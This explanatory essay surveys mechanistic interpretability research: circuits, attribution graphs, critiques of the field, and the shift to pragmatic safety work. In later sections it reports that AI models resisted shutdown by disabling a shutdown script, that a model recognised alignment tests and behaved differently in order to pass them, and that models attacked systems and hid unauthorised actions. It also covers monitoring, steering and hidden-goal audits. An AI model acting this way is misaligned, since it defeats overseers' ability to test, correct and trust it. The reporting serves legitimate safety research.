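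Their main tool, path patching, restricts activation patching to a single route. The researcher inserts the new activation only where it feeds directly into one chosen target, while the other heads keep their original activations. The new activation comes from a run on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so no repeated name reveals the answer. The team first targeted the model's output and found the heads that fed it. They then targeted those heads and continued backwards through the model.

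At the second "John", some heads in the circuit attend to the first "John" and record its position. At the end of the prompt, four other heads use this record to make three later heads, the name movers, attend less to John. The name movers then attend mainly to Mary and copy that name to the output.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Two of them lower the model's preference for the right answer, perhaps to limit its loss when it is wrong. When the team removed all three name movers, the preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

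The circuit also contains induction heads. Here they mainly signal where the first "John" stood, rather than continuing a repeated sequence, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how they do it. An earlier case study had helped them recognise the heads, but they could not learn from it what the heads did in this circuit.

### What the 87% covers

To measure faithfulness, the team replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on prompts with the same template but three unrelated names. The model's preference for the right name fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

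That figure measures how strongly the model favors one of two names over the other. The averages still contain whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute that part of the task. Wang and colleagues also kept the blocks of neurons running. When they removed every block after the first layer, the model couldn't do the task at all, and they left the neurons' role to future work.

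They also tested whether the circuit contained everything the model uses, and it failed. If it did, the circuit and the full model should still match after the same heads are removed from both. They matched when the heads were chosen at random or removed in whole groups, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, most of the model's original score of 3.56. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the two heads that push against the correct answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head version, so a high faithfulness score doesn't identify a unique circuit.

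The explanation led to a prediction that could have failed. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John, whose name was already repeated, had no such effect. They admit that somebody could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

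"Interpretability in the Wild" shows that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small account for most of the model's preference for one name over another on sentences built from 15 templates. The experiment left the neurons running and held the other heads at their average outputs. This result doesn't establish how language models in general identify indirect objects, and finding out whether GPT-2 small uses the same heads for sentences with a different structure takes further experiments. A first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, suggested something more complicated. A few heads again contributed directly to the output, but some of them didn't attend to the two names.

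### Attribution graphs and the "biology" of Claude

By 2025 researchers were tracing computations in a commercial model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. Their method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token.

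The team first trains a stand-in for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of latents, but it learns to produce the same output as a block of neurons from the same input, rather than to copy an activation. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. The version for Haiku had 30 million latents.

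Swapping the transcoder in for the neurons gives a replacement model that is easier to read but only roughly copies the original. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The team therefore makes a further copy for each prompt it studies. It adds the replacement's errors on that prompt back in as extra items that nobody can interpret, and it keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

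With attention fixed, the influence of one latent on another becomes a simple product. If the source latent *s* has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target *t*, then the total input to the target is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a latent for Dallas is active at 2 and its connection to a latent for Texas has a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3. If another latent contributes 1 and the error terms subtract 0.5, the Texas latent receives 3.5 and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so researchers delete the least influential parts of the graph. This typically removes nine tenths of the parts and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The researchers then group the remaining latents by hand and name each group.

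The graph describes the replacement model, so it is still only a hypothesis about Haiku. The team tests it by changing activations in Haiku itself. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut. The team suppressed the Texas latents and switched on those for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Some of the team's checks are less informative, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer and some effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, where the graph can turn out to be wrong.

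Their most surprising case is a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The team had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

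Lindsey and colleagues present their results as case studies and call them "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but can't guarantee it. Their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one word and ignores another, because the method takes attention as given. The team at Anthropic calls the field pre-paradigmatic, a label Sharkey rejects.

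### Hand-picked examples

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, objected in 2023 that interpretability researchers rely too much on hand-picked examples. The work described so far supports this objection well. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". Gao's team chose three circuits that looked simple. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect.

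Choosing only successful examples does little harm to a claim that something exists. One poem is enough to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, provided the experiment is sound. But chosen poems can't show how often it plans, because readers also need to know about the failures. Unusually, Lindsey and colleagues report theirs. They found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or the transcoder had no latent for the word.

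The objection does more damage to claims about methods, because a tool that works on a quarter of prompts will look excellent in a paper that covers only those prompts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with about 30 authors, including Casper, sets a higher standard. It calls for fair comparisons between a method and its competitors on practical tasks that weren't chosen to make the method look good. The review describes such evaluations as relatively uncommon and says that the tools tested this way haven't proved consistently useful. Anthropic's one-in-four figure is only a step towards that standard, because the team chose the prompts and judged for itself which graphs were satisfying.

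### Ideas that are hard to refute

Daniel Tan, who recalled the microprocessor thought experiment, also complained in 2024 that the field's central ideas are too vague to build on. One of these is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. If researchers look for a direction and don't find one, they can blame the data or the model, or decide that the concept was never a real feature. If they do find one, they count it as evidence for the hypothesis. Tan wants a theory that predicts which concepts will have directions.

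Tan has a similar worry about superposition. A sparse autoencoder could produce many latents that people can label without separating overlapping features, although some researchers take such latents as evidence that it has separated them. If a network represented animals by two quantities, leg length and tail length, an autoencoder that merely sorted the network's activations into clusters might produce one latent for snakes, one for giraffes and one for dogs. All three would be easy to label, but none would correspond to leg length or tail length.

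The first complaint is only partly right. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept is a direction, from a weak version, in which some concepts are. Researchers have shown that the strong version is false for some models, so it was precise enough to refute. The weak version has plenty of support, but no single failure could count against it. A loose idea can still be a useful guide, and Tan was fairly confident that superposition is essentially right.

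### Little return, and too much complexity

The harshest critics are Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They write that companies and institutes have spent millions of dollars over more than a decade on methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, with returns that are "roughly nonexistent". They give five examples:

- Images that researchers generate to excite a neuron are often too strange to interpret.
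- Saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers of a model to random values.
- A neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried another dataset and found that it responded to something else.
- Researchers at Google DeepMind needed months to find the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handle one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
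- Sparse autoencoders lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

The Chinchilla example fits the case-study view, but the full list proves less than Hendrycks and Hiscott claim. It includes saliency maps, which aren't mechanistic in Olah's sense. It leaves out the adding network and induction heads, which other researchers have tested repeatedly, so it is too strong to say that no finding has lasted. Interpretability researchers also discovered some of these failures themselves, as they should in a science. The criticism that the methods have seldom been useful in practice still stands. That matters a great deal to anyone funding the work for safety, but a field can produce sound knowledge long before anyone finds a use for it.

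Their second argument is that AI models are complex systems, with many components and many weak connections between them, and that such systems behave in ways that no component does alone. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and alters them to change a model's behaviour.

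This is a good reason to choose the right level of description, but researchers can do that and still study mechanisms. A meteorologist who ignores molecules still explains a storm by its parts, such as fronts and areas of low pressure. Researchers moved from neurons to directions because single neurons were the wrong level, and Sharkey and colleagues count the study of such larger patterns as mechanistic interpretability. Working from the top down also has a drawback, because researchers have to think of a pattern before they can look for it. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise the rhyming poem, but they were able to discover that it planned ahead because their method didn't depend on their guess.

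The third argument, about compression, is harder to answer. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph, because if that were possible, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation therefore has to leave something out, and it tends to leave out rare cases, where many of the risks lie. Anthropic's own results support this argument, since the most consistent finding of the "Biology" paper is the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses.

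Short explanations sometimes help with rare cases. Wang and colleagues used their account of the name circuit to find sentences that confuse GPT-2 small, and Gao's team found a flaw with long lists in the same way. But the argument about compression is convincing against a short explanation of a whole model. Biologists can't fit a cell into a paragraph either, but their knowledge of cells, which fills libraries, is useful because the findings fit together. For interpretability to answer the argument in the same way, its case studies will have to fit together too.

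### What remains unsolved at each step

Lee Sharkey, who argues that the field has a paradigm, led the work on *Open Problems*, a review that explains why the field's findings don't yet fit together. It breaks reverse engineering into three steps: dividing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions.

Nobody knows how to do the first step, dividing a network into parts, properly. Attention heads mix unrelated functions just as neurons do, and the features that should replace both still lack a satisfactory definition. Sparse autoencoders lose a lot of information. When researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents, its performance dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The parts also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder, which shouldn't happen if they are the network's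 fundamental units, as researchers had hoped. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had them.

For the second step, researchers most often collect the inputs that activate a part most strongly and look for a theme. People find themes easily, so this method yields plausible descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen directions. It also encourages researchers to see familiar concepts in a network that may use unfamiliar ones. They can instead calculate how much each input contributed to the part's activation, but many of these calculations are approximations, and some popular ones have produced much the same results regardless of what the model had learned.

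The third step should turn a guess into a finding, and Sharkey and colleagues regret how often researchers have skipped it and presented hypotheses as conclusions. Researchers have good tests available. They can use the description to predict an unusual failure, build a replacement part by hand, as Olah and colleagues did for curve detectors, or try the method on a network whose algorithm they already know. These tests take a lot of time and thought, which is one reason they are rare.

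Researchers divide a network into parts and describe what each part does, and these steps depend on one another. When a prediction fails, the description may be wrong, or the researcher may have divided the network in the wrong place, and the failure alone doesn't show which. A second team that wants to build on the work can't tell whether to keep the description or the division. This is a large part of why findings accumulate without combining into general knowledge.

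Barez and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that the field has yet to become a cumulative discipline, and they blamed much of this on measurement. Researchers who design autoencoders compare how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstruct activations, while those who search for circuits compare faithfulness or the amount of computation required, so it is often impossible to say whether one group's improvement is larger than another's. Researchers also test whether people can understand an explanation more often than they test whether it is true of the model, which rewards persuasive explanations.

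Others who want a science of AI see similar gaps. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical laws. It also treats the field's findings as valuable raw material for a mathematical theory to explain, so case studies could be useful without forming a theory by themselves. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training, objects that most circuit analyses examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. Such analyses show what the network computes but not why it came to compute it. For example, neurons that respond to only one class of image once looked like a promising route to interpretability but turned out to be a side effect of training. Nanda and colleagues' work on the adding network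 is an exception, since they watched the dials form during training.

### What made model organisms add up

Wang and colleagues made Gao's point about model organisms in 2022, before Gao's essay, when they argued that a detailed study of one task in one model might teach researchers about networks in general. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that descriptive work prepared the way for many of biology's conceptual breakthroughs.

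The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study complex AI systems as they would study organisms. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on it, which ordinary tests hadn't predicted. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. However, Kästner and Crook think a separate explanation for each situation can't show how a system works as a whole, so they recommend *coordinated* strategies of discovery, borrowed from the life sciences.

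Biologists met the condition by concentrating on a few species, such as fruit flies, mice and the bacterium *E. coli*, so they could check new results against earlier ones and reuse each other's tools. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of imaging mouse brains, which is easier than imaging the brains of most other animals because researchers can use earlier work to choose which proteins to label when they want to pick out a particular type of neuron.

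Interpretability researchers haven't agreed on a standard network to study, as biologists study the fruit fly. According to *Open Problems*, a good one would be open to everyone, cheap to run and representative of many other networks. Its training data would be public and its training repeatable. It would also exist in several copies trained from different random weights, so that researchers could tell a general pattern from a quirk of one copy. The adding network and GPT-2 meet only some of these criteria. Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't open to everyone, because Anthropic hasn't released its weights, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments on it.

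Agreeing on a model would carry its own risk, because researchers might become expert in a small network and develop methods that don't work on the large ones that raise safety concerns. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the field with neuroscience, where researchers have also struggled to infer mechanisms from complicated systems, and propose five principles for turning local findings into cumulative knowledge. Such principles would help most if many teams followed them, which also takes coordination.

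Biologists also had good reason to expect discoveries about flies to apply to people, because both inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor. Coordination can't give interpretability researchers this advantage, because most networks have no common ancestor. Networks do share designs, training methods and much of the text they learn from, and this may be enough to make them similar inside, but researchers have to establish that similarity for each circuit.

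## The view that usefulness matters more than maturity

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the adding network, came away hoping that researchers might one day understand everything important inside a language model. He went on to run Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and the hope faded. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had once seen a low chance that the field would be "an incredibly big deal" and now saw a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal".

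People who argue about whether interpretability is a science usually agree that it should become one, but Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has other priorities. In its December 2025 essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains that it no longer aims for complete reverse engineering. It now picks problems it expects to matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The team wants more researchers who are concerned about AGI safety to do the same.

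### Why the team changed course

The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still lost information, backup components still made ablation results hard to interpret, and readable networks like Gao's still seemed to take too much compute to scale up. Meanwhile, the most capable models had become harder to explain. A system that writes pages of reasoning, picks each token partly at random and uses outside tools may take thousands of steps to produce one result, while a typical circuit covers the choice of a single token.

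Google DeepMind thinks that some legible structure drives the main features of a network's behaviour, but that a long tail of messy rules of thumb also matters for performance. Researchers have had their successes with the legible structure and made little progress on the rest. This makes it hard to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because the part they don't understand could contain deception. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he no longer expects interpretability to provide such a guarantee, and that he doesn't expect any other method to either.

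The other, more encouraging reason was that models had begun to show behaviour the team could study directly, such as acting differently when they suspect a test. Before this, safety researchers had mostly had to speculate about such behaviour. The team had also found that an incomplete understanding was often enough to be useful.

Google DeepMind doesn't want ambitious work to stop. It regards complete reverse engineering as one bet among several and would judge it, like the others, by what it enables people to do rather than by how closely the resulting explanation approximates the network. By this standard, Gao's bracket circuit is valuable because it could be used to predict that ordinary models would mishandle long lists, while its small size would count for little by itself.

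### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Researchers who worry about future AI can't experiment on it yet. Nanda's team therefore starts with a goal, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping future models from acting differently during tests. It then chooses a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. For example, it could take a current model that behaves differently during tests and try to make it stop. For every proxy task, the team asks whether success would convince it that it had got closer to the goal.

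The team came to value proxy tasks through its work on sparse autoencoders. In early 2024 it kept making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately and sparsely, but nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error would make possible. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admitted to having learned little in those months. The team learned much more once it tried to use the autoencoders. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but did worse than simpler tools when the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

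This experience also led the team to adopt a rule it calls method minimalism. Under this rule, researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when these fail.

The team followed the rule when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving a series of maths problems, the model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply, although its behaviour looked like self-protection. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always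 complied.

Nanda's team had solved the puzzle without looking inside the model. But the explanation didn't cover every model. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. Nanda's team could only guess why, because it had no access to those models' internals.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that much of this isn't mechanistic interpretability. The team no longer thinks that studying a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. Its scope now includes any work that uses a model's internals, whatever the purpose, and any work that helps people understand a model, whatever the method.

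### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests

The team's motivating example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model behaved badly in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, one of which used a series of emails to tempt it into blackmail. The result was misleading because Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

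A small group led by Jack Lindsey tried to remove this recognition from the model's activations. The simplest way to do this takes two prompts, one which tells the model that it is in a test and one which tells it that it is talking to a real user. The researcher records the activations on each, $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{real}}$, and subtracts one from the other to get a direction, called a steering vector. The researcher then subtracts some multiple α of it from the model's activations *h* while the model works:

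$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}})$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations of (5, 2) on the test prompt and (1, 2) on the other. The steering vector is the difference, (4, 0). If the activations during a blackmail test are (6, 3), subtracting the vector once leaves (2, 3). This reduces the activation of the first neuron, which distinguished the two prompts, and leaves the second unchanged.

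Sonnet misbehaved about 8% of the time when Anthropic subtracted a vector of this kind. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Anthropic also steered with latents from sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years working on, and these did no better. Nanda said in the talk that the field's ambitious reverse engineering had been basically useless here.

That is a little harsh, because the latents helped to show where the problem came from, even though a cruder tool suppressed it just as well. The news site Transformer reported in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that Anthropic had also followed the model's internal representations through training, and that those for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger.

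Lindsey's group only partly understood Sonnet. The group didn't need to know how the model recognised a test, or how that changed the model's decisions, to show that the 0% score couldn't be trusted. Its simple method made an alignment test informative again after the test had stopped working, which is a real achievement.

But the 8% isn't the true rate of misbehaviour either. A steering vector removes everything that distinguishes the two prompts, which may include more than the idea of a test. It might also push the model towards bad behaviour that it would never otherwise show. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts it happened. Its essay also mentions that several other vectors stopped Sonnet from talking about tests without making it blackmail anyone. *Tim Hua's Shortform* likewise notes that steering only sometimes increased misaligned responses. So the rate depends on the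 vector, and researchers can't simply pick the vector that produces the most misbehaviour, because they would be selecting for the result they were supposed to measure. To know which rate to believe, they would need to know what each vector changes inside the model. Building an accurate test would therefore take more than the partial understanding that was enough to expose the broken one.

The problem was at least worth choosing, since it has persisted. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Sonnet 5, mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic said this had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly.

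### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best-known advocate of complete understanding, and it developed the attribution graphs as part of that programme. In December 2026 it announced different priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the old agenda as decomposing models into interpretable components and explaining how they interact to produce behaviour. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

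One reason for the change is that reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved outside tests, for instance by attacking real people's computer systems and trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Somebody has to find out why, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

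The two companies have reached similar positions from almost opposite experiences. In 2025, Nanda's team was impressed by how much it could learn from models' written reasoning, while in 2026 Lindsey worries that this reasoning is becoming less informative. If it is, researchers who follow method minimalism will return to studying models' internals, because the simplest methods will have failed.

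*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) is an example of Anthropic's newer work. It describes a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents that used the method also did better than baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

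A plain English description is much easier to use than a list of latents, but it doesn't explain how the model computes anything. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description can sound right and still be unfaithful, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

### Succeeding without understanding

The most common complaint about proxy tasks is that researchers can succeed at them without learning anything. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly sympathetic review of the DeepMind essay, warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to maximise it. Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that looks for explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", which could do perfectly on a benchmark and miss every model that lies strategically. One reader of the essay asked whether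 Anthropic could steer Sonnet to believe, in everyday use, that it was always in a test. This might reduce the measured misbehaviour to 0% without helping anyone understand Sonnet better.

The team's first answer is that researchers should keep looking for ways the proxy might diverge from the goal, and change the proxy when it does. This is sensible advice, but it depends on researchers noticing the divergence.

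Its second answer, that a proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction about a mechanism instead of a benchmark, is better. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply. Google DeepMind asks only that the prediction be about something that can be described without interpretability terms. The team gives more weight to evidence that steering with a vector makes a model blackmail people more often than to evidence that a latent looks meaningful and has causal effects.

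Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin's work on reasoning models, which Nanda's team supervised, is an example. A reasoning model has had extra training to work through problems in writing. Venhoff and Arcuschin compared one with the base model from which it was made, and found that their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model backtracks to reconsider. When they made the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly competently. They therefore suspected that the extra training had mostly taught the model *when* to backtrack, because the base model could already do it. To test this, they had the base model write the solution and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

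This is a proxy task about understanding, and it could have failed. Wang and colleagues tested their account of the name circuit in a similar way, so the better case studies already meet this part of the pragmatic standard.

Another of the team's examples is Anthropic's exercise in which teams looked for a hidden goal planted in a model. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that it gets at the heart of what interpretability should do for safety. But the teams had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the work amounted to a clever search. A real model with a hidden goal is unlikely to come with such documents.

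A subtler objection is that if work on a model's internals has to outscore easier methods, such as changing a prompt, researchers will abandon many projects that were teaching them how models work. Google DeepMind's standards partly answer this, since they require thorough comparison with baselines only when the contribution is a new method. A project that contributes understanding has to produce a correct, nontrivial prediction instead. However, the team also thinks that most of the field's contributions to safety are about methods, so in practice most of the work would still need the thorough comparison.

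### Curiosity and short horizons

The pragmatic approach may also leave too little room for basic science. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the essay that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. Newton could hardly have predicted how people would use mechanics, especially before he had worked it out. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) replied to the essay by comparing the field with the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, whose craft was changing dramatically in the 17th century.

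Nanda's team lets researchers follow their curiosity, but aims to know within about two weeks whether a direction is working. Researchers who haven't found an objective test of their insights by then should usually try something else. The team also advises against exploring in toy models or in small language models such as GPT-2 small, because the results may be quirks that don't generalise. Projects that use these models need an especially convincing North Star and proxy task. Nanda's own work on the adding network and the work on the name circuit would both have had to meet this higher standard.

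Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which Google DeepMind describes as unusually successful, didn't work this way. One project associated with the group began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two. The researchers then found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent its usual helpful character, and only afterwards looked for practical uses, such as making the model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind essay concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started with a proxy task. It attributes the group's success to excellent judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

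The team replies that the general objection might be right. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but they agree that some researchers should do it. They think too many already do, because researchers enjoy it, and that an additional researcher would therefore do more good by being pragmatic. They admit that they find it hard to tell whether complete reverse engineering is overcrowded.

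This argument is about what one more researcher should work on, so it gets weaker as researchers follow it. Since the essay appeared, Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Someone choosing a project in December 2026 therefore has less reason to think that too many researchers are doing long-term work than someone who read the essay a year earlier.

### Knowing what works and knowing why

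Another reader of the essay thought that solving problems of this kind is what proves a field has a paradigm. If so, pragmatism would give researchers a way to demonstrate that their field is mature. Pragmatism does bear directly on two of the five tests, because a proxy task with a simple baseline measures progress, and an experiment could refute a prediction about an intervention.

The position has much less to do with the other three. Lindsey's group could make a steering vector from two prompts without deciding what the units of a network are. A team that succeeds at its own proxy task hasn't shown that others can replicate the result, and its findings needn't fit with anyone else's. Pragmatists therefore mostly ask whether the field helps rather than whether it is a science.

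That can be a reasonable exchange. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and they were right to prescribe it. Google DeepMind similarly expects knowledge to accumulate as a record of which methods work. Facts about today's models will go out of date, but a method that has succeeded on several problems may succeed on the next. For example, the team helped find latents that track whether a model knows anything about a person or place. It values them more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can turn up things nobody was looking for than for what they reveal about false answers.

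Methods can also go out of date. Researchers can get some of today's models to reveal secrets by writing the beginning of the answer for them, with words such as "My secret plan is", and letting them continue. One commenter expected this trick to stop working as models become more capable and more aware of their situation, and proposed testing it on models that researchers have deliberately given that awareness. That would be a better proxy task, but thinking of it required a theory of why the trick works. Without such a theory, researchers have to retest each method on every new model and hope to notice when it fails.

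Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who the team says influenced its views, accepts much of this. In his exchange with Ngo, he argued that most progress in the world is incremental and that several current lines of safety research could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps without anyone knowing this beforehand. Ngo considers being able to know beforehand one sign that an approach is scientific.

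## Which parts of a network are the right units of analysis?

Unlike chemists, who find the same elements in the same salt and can therefore build on each other's work, interpretability researchers can't yet count on finding the same parts in the same network. For example, one team might study a layer of a language model and report a part that becomes active just before the model lies. A second team that divides the layer differently has no such part, so it can't check the claim. If it used the first team's parts instead, it would test only whether the part is labelled correctly and would have to assume that the division is right.

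*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes the kind of part researchers had hoped to find, called a canonical unit. A list of a network's canonical units would be complete and unique, so everyone would arrive at the same one. Its items would also be atomic, meaning that none breaks down into smaller ones.

The feature is the obvious candidate, but researchers have no definition that settles whether a given direction is one. According to *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, a question posted on an online forum, Chris Olah's team at Anthropic thinks of a feature as "something a large enough neural network would dedicate a neuron to". An advantage of this definition is that it can include features people don't recognise. But as the person asking pointed out, it doesn't explain what such a network would dedicate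 a neuron to. It is also hard to apply to an existing network because it refers to one that nobody has trained. Olah's team admitted the flaw and said it had no better definition.

In practice, many researchers have taken their units from a sparse autoencoder, treating its latents as the network's features. Experiments can test whether these latents are canonical.

### How size and sparsity change the parts

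In the standard sparse autoencoder, λ sets the penalty for using latents. In the simplest case, a property is present at strength *a*, and a single latent with activation *z* points in exactly the right direction. The reconstruction error and the penalty then add up to

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

This is smallest when $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 1, a property present at strength 2 gets an activation of 1.5. A property at strength 0.4 gets none, because any positive activation would add more to the penalty than it would take off the error. With λ = 0.2, the weaker property gets 0.3. The network is the same in both cases, but the researcher's choice of λ changes which properties it seems to represent.

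The penalty also makes the size of the dictionary matter. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each, so a blue square activates two of them. If the directions for blue and square are at right angles and both are present at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination. Its blue-square latent points halfway between the two directions and rebuilds the same activation at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. The larger dictionary gets a better score by replacing the network's six properties with nine combinations of them.

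The latents found in real language models also change with dictionary size. One sparse autoencoder had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A larger one had three instead, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It would be fairly harmless if it only gave a finer view of the same thing, as when a biologist divides a genus into species.

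Absorption is a more serious problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". If both are active on "lion", the sparsity penalty counts both. The penalty is lower if the lion latent also encodes the first letter, so the general latent stays inactive on "lion". Somebody who tested the general latent on "lamp" and "ladder" would label it "starts with L" and miss the exception, which they had no reason to look for.

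*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures both effects in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. It detects splitting by comparing how well the best single latent identifies a first letter with how well the best two do together. Adding the second latent helped a lot for L, so that feature was split between two latents, but it made little difference for N. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders.

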